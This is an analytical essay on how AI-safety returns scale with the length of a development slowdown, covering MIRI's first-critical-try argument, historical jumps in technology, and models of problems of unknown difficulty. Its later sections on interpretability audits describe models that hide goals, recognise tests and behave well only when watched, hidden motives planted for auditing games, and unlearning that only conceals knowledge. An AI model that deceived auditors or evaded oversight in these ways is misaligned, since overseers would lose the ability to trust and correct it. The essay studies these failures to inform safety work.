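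Detection is also only one part of the process. Six independent audits that each catch half of all hidden goals would together catch 98 percent. But if the four later parts, from recognising the danger to holding back the model, each work 80 percent of the time, the process protects people only 40 percent of the time. More audits would barely change that figure. A few months spent finding causes, or binding the company to act on bad results, could raise it a good deal.

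### Getting it right the first time

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that developers must get alignment right on their "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn from failures in weaker systems, but not from a failure on that try, because no one would survive to try again.

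The relevant problems may also not appear in weaker systems. The essay gives the example of a system that deceives its developers by looking more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems that emerge as systems grow more capable, around half of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after it. Researchers can try to produce the later problems in the laboratory ahead of time, but they would have to foresee which problems to produce and find solutions that still work on a much more capable system.

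MIRI's view implies a very sharp threshold. According to MIRI, almost all of the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance of survival, and a field that managed this could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort. If so, researchers could do excellent work for many years and still leave takeover risk close to 100 percent.

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about computer security, offers a mathematical reason for threshold-shaped returns, which is that good work often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement leaves them at 200,000 to 1, and the project is still almost certain to fail. The same improvement would raise a 15 percent chance of success to 47 percent.

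Suppose the odds against solving alignment in time are 1,000 to 1 today, and each extra year of research doubles the odds of success. The chance of success reaches 3 percent after five years, 51 percent after ten and 97 percent after fifteen. If the odds were already even, the same doubling would add 17 points in the first year and less in each later year. As in Gan's model, the two cases differ only in their starting points, so the argument for a threshold here depends on the assumption that the chance of success today is close to zero.

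In MIRI's view, partial understanding might be worth little. Suppose interpretability researchers discover that a moderately powerful system is planning to kill people. MIRI points out that nobody would learn from this how to build a more powerful system that has no such plan. If developers train the model until the warning disappears, they may partly be teaching it to have the same thoughts in a form their tools cannot detect.

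Space probes show that nearly succeeding can be worth little. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts the loss of Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. Engineers lost contact with the probe after eleven months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Their best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. They understood the physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but could not reproduce eleven months in zero gravity.

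Being able to send corrections later helps only while the means of sending them still works. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact.

These examples were all picked from failures. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. Carlsmith's essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* adds the Moon landing, a very complex project that succeeded at the first attempt. Engineers usually manage this by practising in situations where mistakes do less harm but which resemble the real one closely enough. Carlsmith also observes that a first critical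 try is frightening only if failure is fairly likely. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try too, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries about it because poisoning is so unlikely.

Much therefore depends on how closely today's systems resemble the first ones that could take over. The reviewer sees nothing in experience with AI so far to suggest a single point after which recovery is impossible. A commenter on the review replies that gradual progress doesn't help, because developers must still apply what they learned when failures were survivable to a period when they are not. That is true, but gradual progress makes the last safe system more like the first dangerous one, so the lessons are more likely to carry over.

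There may also be no single first try. Carlsmith defines a critical try as a situation in which an AI system could take over if it chose to. If people, institutions and other defences stay strong enough that no one system could succeed, a system's failures remain correctable and imperfect methods remain useful. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible and worth working towards. Preventing a group of AI systems from becoming able to take over together is harder, because people may come to rely on some powerful systems to restrain others. Carlsmith expects such a group to exist eventually if AI development continues unabated.

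Partial methods may be enough for the next model even if MIRI is right about superintelligence. Anthropic's argument for layered audits covers systems at about the level of human experts, and Anthropic concedes that its main assumptions are likely to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. The hope is that by then, human-level systems that passed the audits will be doing much of the safety research. If partial methods are enough for the next model but not for superintelligence, a few extra months of research could be very useful for the next model and nearly useless as preparation for superintelligence.

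MIRI objects that a safe but limited system does not stop a careless developer from building a dangerous one six months later. This objection is much weaker if the slowdown binds everyone, because the agreement would then stop that developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI's technical governance team, proposes such an agreement, which would stay in force until alignment is solved, potentially for decades.

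Scher and colleagues argue for a long halt, but they expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from failure. Researchers could not observe those problems during a halt below that level, so the halt works only if theory or experiments on weaker systems can substitute for observing them. *AGI Ruin* describes having a single try, even with unlimited time, as a terrifying challenge by historical standards. Someone who fully accepts the argument about first tries should therefore not be certain that even decades of extra time would be enough to reach the threshold.

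### How often progress jumps

The history of technology gives some idea of how common sudden progress is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for jumps in 38 trends, including the speed of crossing the Atlantic, the height of buildings and the strength of chess programs. For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the advance came. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, it would take 100 years to reach 800 at that rate, so reaching 800 in five years counts as a jump of 95 years.

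*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 20 of the 38 trends it examined contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Twelve of those 20 had a jump of at least a century that also stood out clearly from what came before. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, caused all of these larger jumps. On average, these jumps account for about 14 percent of the total progress in a trend, so most progress still came in smaller steps.

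These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly and chose cases from them without a formal procedure, so the group treats its figures as a rough upper limit. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumed that a third of them would survive a closer look. That would be 8 percent of technologies, compared with 32 percent of the trends in the AI Impacts study. A commenter on the survey thinks even 8 percent may be too high.

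In the AI Impacts study, 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 73 jumps of ten years or more in total. Six others that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two such jumps, both of less than a century. Takeover risk is more like overall performance than a single feature, because it depends on how well many safeguards work together. This counts somewhat against a sharp threshold, though six trends are not many and none of them concerned safety from a hostile machine.

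The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic comes closest to a maturity threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about the speed of an ocean liner, and planes got faster and flew further in the years that followed. These improvements didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace concludes that years of gradual improvement affected the record all at once, when planes could fly far enough to cross the ocean.

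AI Impacts found that penicillin brought no jump of ten or more years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, although it seems an equally good candidate for one. Doctors already had a drug that was much more unpleasant to take, but patients who took it did nearly as well. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. An alignment method that works half the time could still help, as the older drug did, or it could be like a plane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic, which is useless for crossing it.

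## When nobody knows where the threshold lies

If nobody knows where the threshold is, someone can believe that alignment research achieves almost nothing until it crosses that threshold and still expect the first months of a slowdown to be the most valuable.

Suppose that crossing the threshold would cut takeover risk by 30 percentage points, and that a forecaster considers ten dates for it equally likely: 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 20, 32, 50, 75 and 110 months into a slowdown. For any one date, the returns curve is a single step, but the average of the ten curves rises steeply and then flattens. A three-month slowdown is long enough in two of the ten cases, so it cuts risk by 6 points on average. Twelve months are enough in five cases and cut it by 15 points, and sixty months are enough in eight and cut it by 24.

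Write T* for the unknown number of extra months that researchers need to reach the threshold, and B for the fall in risk when they reach it. The expected value of a slowdown that gains t months is then

V(t) = B · P(T* ≤ t).

The probability on the right, as a function of t, is the cumulative distribution of T*. The marginal return of a month is B times the chance that the threshold falls in that month. Returns therefore diminish if each month is less likely than the last to contain the threshold, and rise if each month is more likely to.

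People who live through the slowdown will see no benefit at first and then, if the slowdown lasts long enough, the full benefit at once. The average curve does not show what any of them will experience.

### A threshold that could be almost anywhere

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, studied how to set priorities among problems when nobody knows how hard they are, even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, each problem has a difficulty D. Spending D resources solves the problem, and spending any less achieves nothing.

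Someone this ignorant about D has little reason to think it lies between 10 and 20 units rather than between 20 and 40. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests treating every doubling within some plausible range as equally likely. This is an approximation, but in the example Cotton-Barratt draws, it is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the range.

The same assumption can be applied to a slowdown. Suppose T* lies somewhere between 1 and 120 months and is equally likely to fall in any doubling of time. There are log₂ 120, or about 6.9, doublings between 1 and 120 months, and log₂ t of them come before month t. The chance of success by month t is the first number divided into the second, which is the same in natural logarithms:

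P(T* ≤ t) = ln t / ln 120.

This gives a 23 percent chance of success by 3 months, 52 percent by 12, 66 percent by 24 and 86 percent by 60. Each doubling of the time adds about 14 percentage points, but takes twice as long as the one before. The fourth month adds 6 points, the thirteenth adds 1.7 and the sixty-first adds 0.3.

The result also shows what goes wrong when people treat their best guess as certain. The median of T* in this distribution is 11 months. A planner who assumed T* was exactly 11 months would call a 9-month slowdown worthless and a 12-month slowdown a complete success, when their chances of success are actually 46 and 52 percent.

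As a rough test of real ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 months, should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the answer. The range of 1 to 120 months is too narrow to pass, because each tenfold range within it has a 48 percent chance. To pass, the distribution would have to stretch from 1 month to about 180 years, and the chance of success would fall to 32 percent by 12 months and 53 percent by 60. Returns would still diminish, but even a 60-month slowdown would fail almost half the time.

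Cotton-Barratt also describes cases where the approximation fails. A problem may combine a part of unknown difficulty with a part of known length. If developers would need 18 months to test and install any solution, however quickly researchers found it, the chance of success would be zero for the first 18 months and only then start to rise. If there is a slow method that is sure to work, much of the probability is concentrated at the time that method takes.

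A more serious difficulty is that Cotton-Barratt's formula counts all the resources ever spent on a problem, while the calculation above counts only the months since the slowdown began. Suppose researchers have already done five years of work at today's pace, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in any doubling between five and fifty years of total work. Then 3 extra months give a 2 percent chance of success, 12 months give 8 percent, 24 give 15 percent and 60 give 30 percent. The first year adds 8 percentage points and the fifth still adds almost 5, so the curve is close to a straight line. Not knowing where the threshold lies makes the first few months much more valuable than later ones only if earlier work counts for little, as it might if the arrival of human-level AI sets off the burst of progress that Bostrom expects.

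Steady growth in research also keeps the returns to each extra month from diminishing, even though each extra unit of research adds less than the last. Cotton-Barratt shows in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) that if spending grows at a constant percentage rate, the chance of success is the same every year until total research reaches the end of the plausible range for the threshold. For example, if the total amount of research ever done doubles each year, each year adds the same chance of success because each doubling does.

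### One problem or many

The curves so far describe one all-or-nothing problem. For a field with many problems, Cotton-Barratt argues that the actual returns, not just the average over possible cases, should be roughly logarithmic. Suppose the problems range in difficulty from 1 unit of work to 1,000, with similar numbers between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, and 100 and 1,000. Each group yields roughly the same total benefit but takes ten times as much work as the group before.

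This pattern depends little on how well researchers choose what to work on. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, and researchers know so little that they work on all of them at once. They have solved 16 after 200 units of work and 58 after 1,000. At 1,000, another unit of work yields roughly a quarter as much benefit as it did at 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

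Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, supports the prediction with data on drug approvals, historical research progress and experience curves, which show how an industry improves as it gains experience. None of this data concerns alignment, and two of the argument's assumptions conflict with the threshold view. Cotton-Barratt assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the others, because otherwise the returns would jump when somebody made it. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that the benefits of separate solutions add up, but if a safety process has five parts that must all work, solving four of them may bring almost no benefit.

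If alignment consists of many separate problems, takeover risk should start falling early in a slowdown, and researchers should have a growing list of solved problems after a year. If it depends on one big problem, they may have nothing to show after a year, even though slowing down was a good bet.

### When later months are worth more

Someone can be unsure about T* and still think some values are much more likely than others. A researcher might expect alignment to take about five years, consider three or seven years quite possible, and almost rule out the first twelve months. For this researcher, each month until about year five is more likely to contain the threshold than the month before. Returns therefore rise throughout any slowdown shorter than about five years, and in a longer one they diminish after that point.

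Returns usually rise when most of the probability lies beyond the longest available slowdown, but not always. If T* is equally likely to fall in any doubling between one month and a thousand years, five years has a 56 percent chance of being too short. But T* is still more likely to fall in the first month after that one-month minimum than in any later month, so returns diminish from there.

The table compares three curves, using numbers invented for illustration. In each, takeover risk starts at 40 percent and can fall to 10 percent, so a slowdown can reduce it by at most 30 percentage points.

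| Extra research time | Early gains | Threshold anywhere from 1 to 120 months | Threshold near 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.8 points | 6.9 points | 0.05 points |
| 12 months | 25.9 points | 15.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 24 months | 29.5 points | 19.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 60 months | 30.0 points | 25.7 points | 29.4 points |

The early-gains curve is an exponential decay, 30 · (1 − e^(−t/6)), in which research removes about 63 percent of the avoidable risk every six months. The middle column multiplies 30 points by ln t / ln 120. The last column uses a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

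V(t) = 30 · [L(t) − L(0)], where L(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 36)/6)).

The curve is steepest at 36 months, and the 6 sets how gradual the rise is. The curve can describe either a method that matures gradually around month 36 or a sharp threshold that probably lies within about a year of then.

All three curves end at nearly the same point, so people who disagree completely about the value of a three-month slowdown could still agree about the value of a five-year one.

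### A certain year or a gamble on two

Suppose a government can either take a guaranteed 12-month slowdown or hold out for a stronger agreement, with a 50% chance of getting 24 months and a 50% chance of getting none. Both options average 12 months.

If the gains come early, the government should take the certain year, which saves 25.9 points, compared with an average of 14.7 for the gamble. If the threshold is near 36 months, it should gamble, because the gamble saves 1.8 points and the certain year saves only 0.5. If the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 120 months, the certain year is better, saving 15.6 points compared with 10 for the gamble.

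The gamble is worth half of what 24 months would save, so the certain year is worth more only if the first year saves more than the second. This is true with early gains, where the first year saves 25.9 points and the second only 3.5. With a threshold near 36 months, the first year saves 0.5 points and the second 3.0, so the gamble is worth more. On a graph, the certain year is the better choice if the curve at 12 months is above the straight line joining its points at 0 and 24 months, as it is when the curve flattens over that period.

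The odds of getting the full 24 months may also be uneven. If gains come early, the government should hold out only if the chance is above 88 percent, whereas a 13 percent chance is enough if there is a threshold near 36 months.

However, believing in a threshold is not always a reason to gamble. Suppose the choice is between a certain 48 months and an even chance of 36 or 60. With the threshold near 36 months, the certain option saves 26.3 points and the gamble saves 22.2. The curve is flattening by 48 months, so losing a year reduces the savings by more than gaining a year increases them. A campaigner who believes in a threshold should take risks to get beyond a short slowdown, then become cautious once a long one is within reach.

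A government that doesn't know which curve is right should average them. If it gives equal weight to early gains and to a threshold near 36 months, the certain year saves 13.2 points and the gamble 8.2. The gamble becomes the better choice only if the government is at least about 90 percent confident in the distant threshold. The required confidence is so high because gambling loses 11.2 points on average if gains come early, while taking the certain year loses only 1.3 if the threshold is near 36 months.

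That asymmetry is specific to this choice. If holding out could gain five years instead of two, playing safe would be a much bigger mistake when the threshold is distant.

### What old conjectures can teach

A forecaster might hope to estimate T* from how long people took to solve other hard problems. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) presents data of this kind from AI Impacts. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, noted when mathematicians proposed and resolved each one, and updated the list in 2020. It then estimated the share still open at each age, using a method that accounts for unresolved conjectures.

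The data closely fit an exponential curve on which half of all conjectures are still open after 117 years. The chance of a solution is about 0.6 percent a year, however long a conjecture has been open. If alignment were a problem of this kind, a one-year slowdown would have a 0.6 percent chance of success and a ten-year slowdown a 5.8 percent chance. The returns curve would be very low and almost straight over any realistic slowdown.

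The record has weaknesses even as a description of mathematics. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make solutions look more common than they are. Especially hard conjectures may also be better known, which would have the opposite effect. The record has few data points for the oldest conjectures, and the fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years.

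The curve also measures time in calendar years and doesn't account for how many people were working. Cotton-Barratt discusses a distribution in which the chance that the next unit of work solves a problem is inversely proportional to the work already done. If total work grows by a constant percentage each year, the growth in units offsets the decline in the chance per unit, and the chance per year stays constant. Returns to effort could therefore have diminished steeply while a growing number of mathematicians kept the rate at a steady 0.6 percent. A team of fixed size working through a slowdown would not have that growth to offset diminishing returns.

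The most important reason to distrust the record is that AI has since changed how quickly people solve such problems. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, after AI had helped to solve dozens of others within a few months (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) summarizes the same analysis and equates the last six months with about 25 years of normal progress. Of 300 leading problems, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 in 2026, and people working alone resolved seven. A forecaster who relied on the old record would have given each open conjecture a 0.3 percent chance of being resolved in any six months.

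The difficulty of problems still seems to vary enormously for AI, much as Cotton-Barratt assumes it does for people. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, in October 2026, released results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time, but more than 3,600 problems produced no result.

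Alignment may not speed up as much as mathematics has. A conjecture is a fixed statement, and a computer can check a proof of it. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. Nobody has an equivalent check that a powerful AI system is aligned, and the systems researchers need to align keep changing.

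Forecasters must rely mostly on the judgement of people who know the field, and these people disagree widely. Amodei expects a year or two of extra work to make a large difference, while Soares considers even 25 years optimistic for the research that people cannot do in parallel. A two-year slowdown would therefore have a good chance of reaching the threshold on Amodei's view but almost none on Soares's. If we average the two views, the chance of success rises somewhat early on, stays flat for a long time and perhaps rises again decades later, so the returns neither simply diminish nor follow a single threshold.

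### When a slowdown ends without success

If a two-year slowdown is about to end and researchers have not reached the threshold, the returns curve alone is not enough to decide whether to extend the slowdown.

If takeover risk falls smoothly along the early-gains curve in the table, two years of research remove 29.5 of the 30 points, and a third year would remove only about 0.5. But the same curve could describe a single sharp threshold that, until it is reached, has the same chance of being reached each month, with an average wait of six months. In that case, there is about a 1 in 55 chance that two years pass without success. If they do, takeover risk is still 40 percent, and a third year would lower it by 25.9 points on average. Before the slowdown, the expected benefit of extra time is the same in both cases, but if two years have passed without reaching the threshold, a third year is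 worth about fifty times as much as it would be if risk had fallen smoothly.

In general, after t months without success, the forecaster updates the distribution by ruling out every T* up to t and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. The table gives the resulting chance that researchers reach the threshold in the next twelve months. The middle column starts with a 50% chance that T* lies in the left column's range of 1 to 120 months and a 50% chance that 120 months are not enough.

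| Months without success | T* anywhere from 1 to 120 months | Even chance that 120 months are not enough | T* near 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 26% | 2% |
| 12 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 24 | 25% | 6% | 43% |
| 36 | 24% | 5% | 76% |
| 60 | 26% | 3% | 86% |

Someone who expects the threshold near 36 months should expect no success in the first two years of a slowdown, and their case for an extension grows stronger with time. Ending the slowdown after two years would mean giving up just when success was becoming likely. In the middle column, by contrast, two years without success raise the chance that ten years are not enough from 50 to 75 percent, and another year looks much less promising than the first one did.

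The chances in the left column stop falling after about 38 months only because the forecaster is certain that 120 months are enough. As that limit approaches, the remaining probability is spread over fewer months. Any case for an extension that rests on such a limit is suspect, since few people could honestly rule out a threshold at 130 months.

An extension can be worthwhile even when its chance of success is low, so bad news alone doesn't rule one out. In the middle column, a third year has a 6 percent chance of saving 30 points, or 1.9 points on average. Carlsmith calculates that delay becomes worthwhile at somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point a year. A sixth year would save about 1 point on average, which is the top of that range. Past disappointing years matter to the decision only as evidence about future years.

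### Why the research failed

How much a failure should discourage people depends on what researchers tried. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who invents approaches to a problem and divides effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never works. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach takes longer to succeed if the problem is hard. When an approach fails, the solver cannot tell whether it was flawed or the problem is hard.

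A year of failed work on one approach can be much stronger evidence that the approach is invalid than that the problem is hard. Suppose the approach has an even chance of being valid and the problem has an even chance of being hard. A valid approach succeeds at an average rate of twice a year on an easy problem and once a year on a hard one. After a year without success, the chance that the approach is valid drops from 50 to 20 percent, but the chance that the problem is hard rises only from 50 to 55 percent.

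If a year of work on a second approach also fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 59 percent. The chance that the first approach is valid also rises slightly, to 21 percent, because the problem's difficulty is now a somewhat more likely explanation for its failure. In Wu's model, it is therefore sometimes best to return to an abandoned approach. If everyone knew how hard the problem was, returning to one would never be worthwhile.

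Wu also finds that a solver who was willing to start should never stop inventing new approaches, provided even a hard problem is solvable. After failing for a very long time, the solver becomes convinced that all the existing approaches are flawed. The solver learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from working on a flawed approach, so their estimate of that difficulty returns to where it began, and inventing another approach seems worthwhile again. But if a hard problem might be impossible, the solver eventually stops inventing them.

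If every laboratory pursues the same approach during a slowdown and it fails, that is therefore weak evidence that alignment will take decades. Extending the slowdown would make sense if researchers had a different approach to try. If they had worked seriously on many unrelated approaches and all had failed, a government would have more reason to think the threshold was far away. However, Wu's solver loses nothing by working longer on an existing approach, whereas delay has real downsides.

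Researchers usually have some idea of how far they are from success. Cotton-Barratt points out that nobody expects another $100 to solve fusion today, because people can see that the solution is not that close. Aircraft designers before 1919 could likewise measure a plane's range and compare it with the width of the Atlantic. If alignment researchers had a similar measure, and it showed that a slowdown had covered most of the distance to the threshold, they would have a strong case for extending it. Without such a measure, they might struggle to tell steady progress from a dead end.

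A slowdown can also be shorter if it ends as soon as researchers succeed. With T* anywhere from 1 to 120 months, a slowdown of exactly 24 months has a 66 percent chance of success. A slowdown with a 24-month limit that ends once researchers reach the threshold has the same chance and lasts about 13 months on average.

All of this assumes that people can recognise success. They could end the slowdown while takeover risk was still 40 percent because they wrongly believed that researchers had passed the threshold. Researchers might also pass it without noticing and ask for years of unnecessary delay. Both errors are more likely if the evidence of success comes from an audit that cannot reliably tell an aligned model from one that hides its goals.

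## Do interpretability audits have a maturity threshold?

Audits that look inside a model are the leading example of a method that might be nearly useless until it matures. Whether this is true depends on how people use the results. A developer can hold back a model because an audit found a problem, or release a model because an audit found nothing, but the second use requires a much more reliable audit.

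### From a suspicion to its cause

An audit usually starts with a suspicion, for example that a model would sabotage its developer's research. The auditors describe situations in which the model might do this, and software does much of the remaining work. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, simulates each situation, runs the model in it, adjusts to what the model does, and picks out the most interesting transcripts for people to read.

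So far the auditors have only studied behaviour, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. So they also look at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it converts text into as it works. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn these numbers into plain English. One copy of the model writes a short explanation of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Nobody can check directly what an activation means, so the researchers train the two copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original as closely as possible.

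In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16 percent of the time that it suspected a test, although it never wrote this. In real conversations the figure was below 1 percent. An auditor who read only the model's words would have missed these suspicions, and might have credited the model with good behaviour that it shows only when it thinks someone is checking.

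The last step is to find the cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the explanations helped researchers find the training data that caused this. Developers who know the cause can remove it and retrain, which is safer than training against the symptom alone.

The explanations are sometimes wrong. They may mention a phrase that isn't in the text, which an auditor can catch by rereading it. A similar mistake about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

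For a mature audit, auditors would know how often it misses misaligned models and how often it wrongly flags good ones, including among models that nobody had built for the test. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* lists validation as one of the two main difficulties with audits, because it is hard to be sure an audit has caught everything.

### Clearing a model and raising an alarm

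Suppose 20 percent of models are misaligned, and an audit detects 60 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 models, the audit passes 80 of the 200 misaligned ones and 720 of the 800 good ones. A model that passes therefore still has an 80 in 800, or 10 percent, chance of being misaligned.

In general, let p be the share of models that are misaligned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

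P(misaligned after a clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P(misaligned after an alarm) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

| Detection rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean audit | Chance of misalignment after an alarm | Share of all models that are misaligned and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 67% | 4% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 69% | 2% |
| 97% | 0.8% | 71% | 0.6% |
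| 99% | 0.3% | 71% | 0.2% |

The information improves smoothly from row to row. But if a regulator allows a release only when the chance of misalignment is below 1 percent, the audit must detect more than about 96 percent of misaligned models. Under that rule, no models could be released after years of work raised detection from 60 to 90 percent, but most could be once it reached 97 percent.

An alarm is already useful when the audit detects 60 percent of misaligned models, because it raises the chance of misalignment from 20 to 60 percent. To make an individual alarm more convincing, auditors need fewer false alarms, since better detection hardly helps. If this audit wrongly flagged only 1 percent of good models, an alarm would raise the chance of misalignment to 94 percent.

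Now consider a company that releases every model except those an audit flags. With no audit, 20 percent of the models it builds are misaligned and released. An audit that catches 60 percent of misaligned models cuts this to 8 percent, and each further percentage point of detection cuts it by another 0.2 percentage points. For this company, the returns to better audits are linear, with no threshold.

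If a company releases nothing until an audit clears it, its caution protects people while the audit is still poor, and the audit's maturity determines when the company can stop waiting. If a slowdown ends on a fixed date and companies then release whatever passes, every improvement in audits before that date helps. If the slowdown is supposed to last until somebody can show that a model is safe, a company whose audit falls short of the threshold must either keep waiting or break its own rule. There is also a threshold if companies ignore alarms from an audit they do not trust.

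The 96 percent figure depends on the assumed share of misaligned models. If half of all models were misaligned, the same rule would require just over 99 percent detection. The requirement would fall to 83 percent if 5 percent were misaligned, and to 56 percent if 2 percent were. Better training methods can therefore lower the detection rate needed for maturity, even if the audit doesn't improve. This connects the two views of returns, since a quick fix that makes misalignment rarer also makes a mediocre audit more useful. An optimist and a pessimist can also agree on an audit's error rates but disagree about whether it is mature, because they assume different shares of misaligned models.

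### Several weak audits together

The main reply to the threshold view is that developers can combine several weak audits, as Anthropic plans to do in its bumpers proposal, instead of waiting for one excellent audit. In the example above, three independent audits that each detect 60 percent of misaligned models would together detect 94 percent. A model that passed all three would have a 2.1 percent chance of being misaligned. A fourth such audit would lower the chance to just below 1 percent, so four audits that are far from mature could together satisfy the regulator.

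More audits also mean more false alarms. Together, three audits wrongly flag 27 percent of good models, and four flag 34 percent. Under Anthropic's plan a flag starts an investigation, so a high false-alarm rate is tolerable if investigations are quick and usually reach a clear answer. But they may be slow or inconclusive. Anthropic expects some findings to be ambiguous, because behavioural tests don't clearly distinguish a mistake from an intentional pattern of bad behaviour. It also says that how far to investigate should depend partly on whether competitors are taking greater risks. A slowdown that applied to those competitors would give auditors more time to follow up weak signals.

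Like other layers of protection, though, audits can share a weakness. Suppose one misaligned model in ten hides its goals in a way that defeats every available audit. Even if the audits caught every other misaligned model and never flagged an aligned one, a clean result would still leave a 2.4 percent chance of misalignment. Meeting the 1 percent rule would require a method that works on the models the others miss, so inventing that method would be another threshold.

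Repeated retraining also gives misaligned models more chances to pass. In the worst case, a flaw in the training method makes every attempt misaligned. Three independent audits that each catch 60 percent of misaligned models would then pass each attempt 6.4 percent of the time. If the developers kept retraining until a model passed, they would have a 48 percent chance of passing a misaligned one within ten rounds. Anthropic thinks that with excellent versions of all its tests, developers could plausibly go through thousands of rounds without seriously weakening the tests. In the worst case, keeping the chance of a mistake below 1 percent over a thousand rounds would require tests that together miss no more than about one misaligned model in 100,000.

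Some fixes may also hide a problem while appearing to remove it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and most seemed to hide the knowledge but leave it in the model. A developer who retested such a model only by asking it questions could easily conclude that the fix had worked.

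Anthropic suggests testing the whole set of audits by giving researchers full knowledge of it and asking them to build a misaligned model that passes. Developers would find a gap if the researchers succeeded, but would learn much less if they failed, because the researchers would have tried only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

### Games with planted flaws

Researchers have measured detection mainly by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them. In 2025, Marks and co-authors at Anthropic ran a blind game in which one team introduced an alignment problem into a model and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one of them succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools, according to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

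The tools had an advantage in those early games because they helped auditors trace a model's odd behaviour back to the training data that had caused it. In practice, the responsible data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible, so in 2026 Anthropic tested auditors who could not see the training data. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motive behind dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors won by identifying the motive, which they did between 12 and 15 percent of the time with the plain-English explanations of activations. Without the explanations, they won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

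That is at least a fourfold improvement from one new method, but the auditors still failed in about 85 percent of attempts. Naming a motive is also harder than noticing that something is wrong. A model that puts chocolate in every recipe would worry its developers long before anyone could explain the behavior. The game measures whether auditors can find the cause, which matters more for repairing a model than for withholding it from release.

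Anthropic has also automated much of the work. One of the systems in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, built to assess Claude 4, holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a sample this small is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in two ways, then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. After each audit, the agent could submit up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

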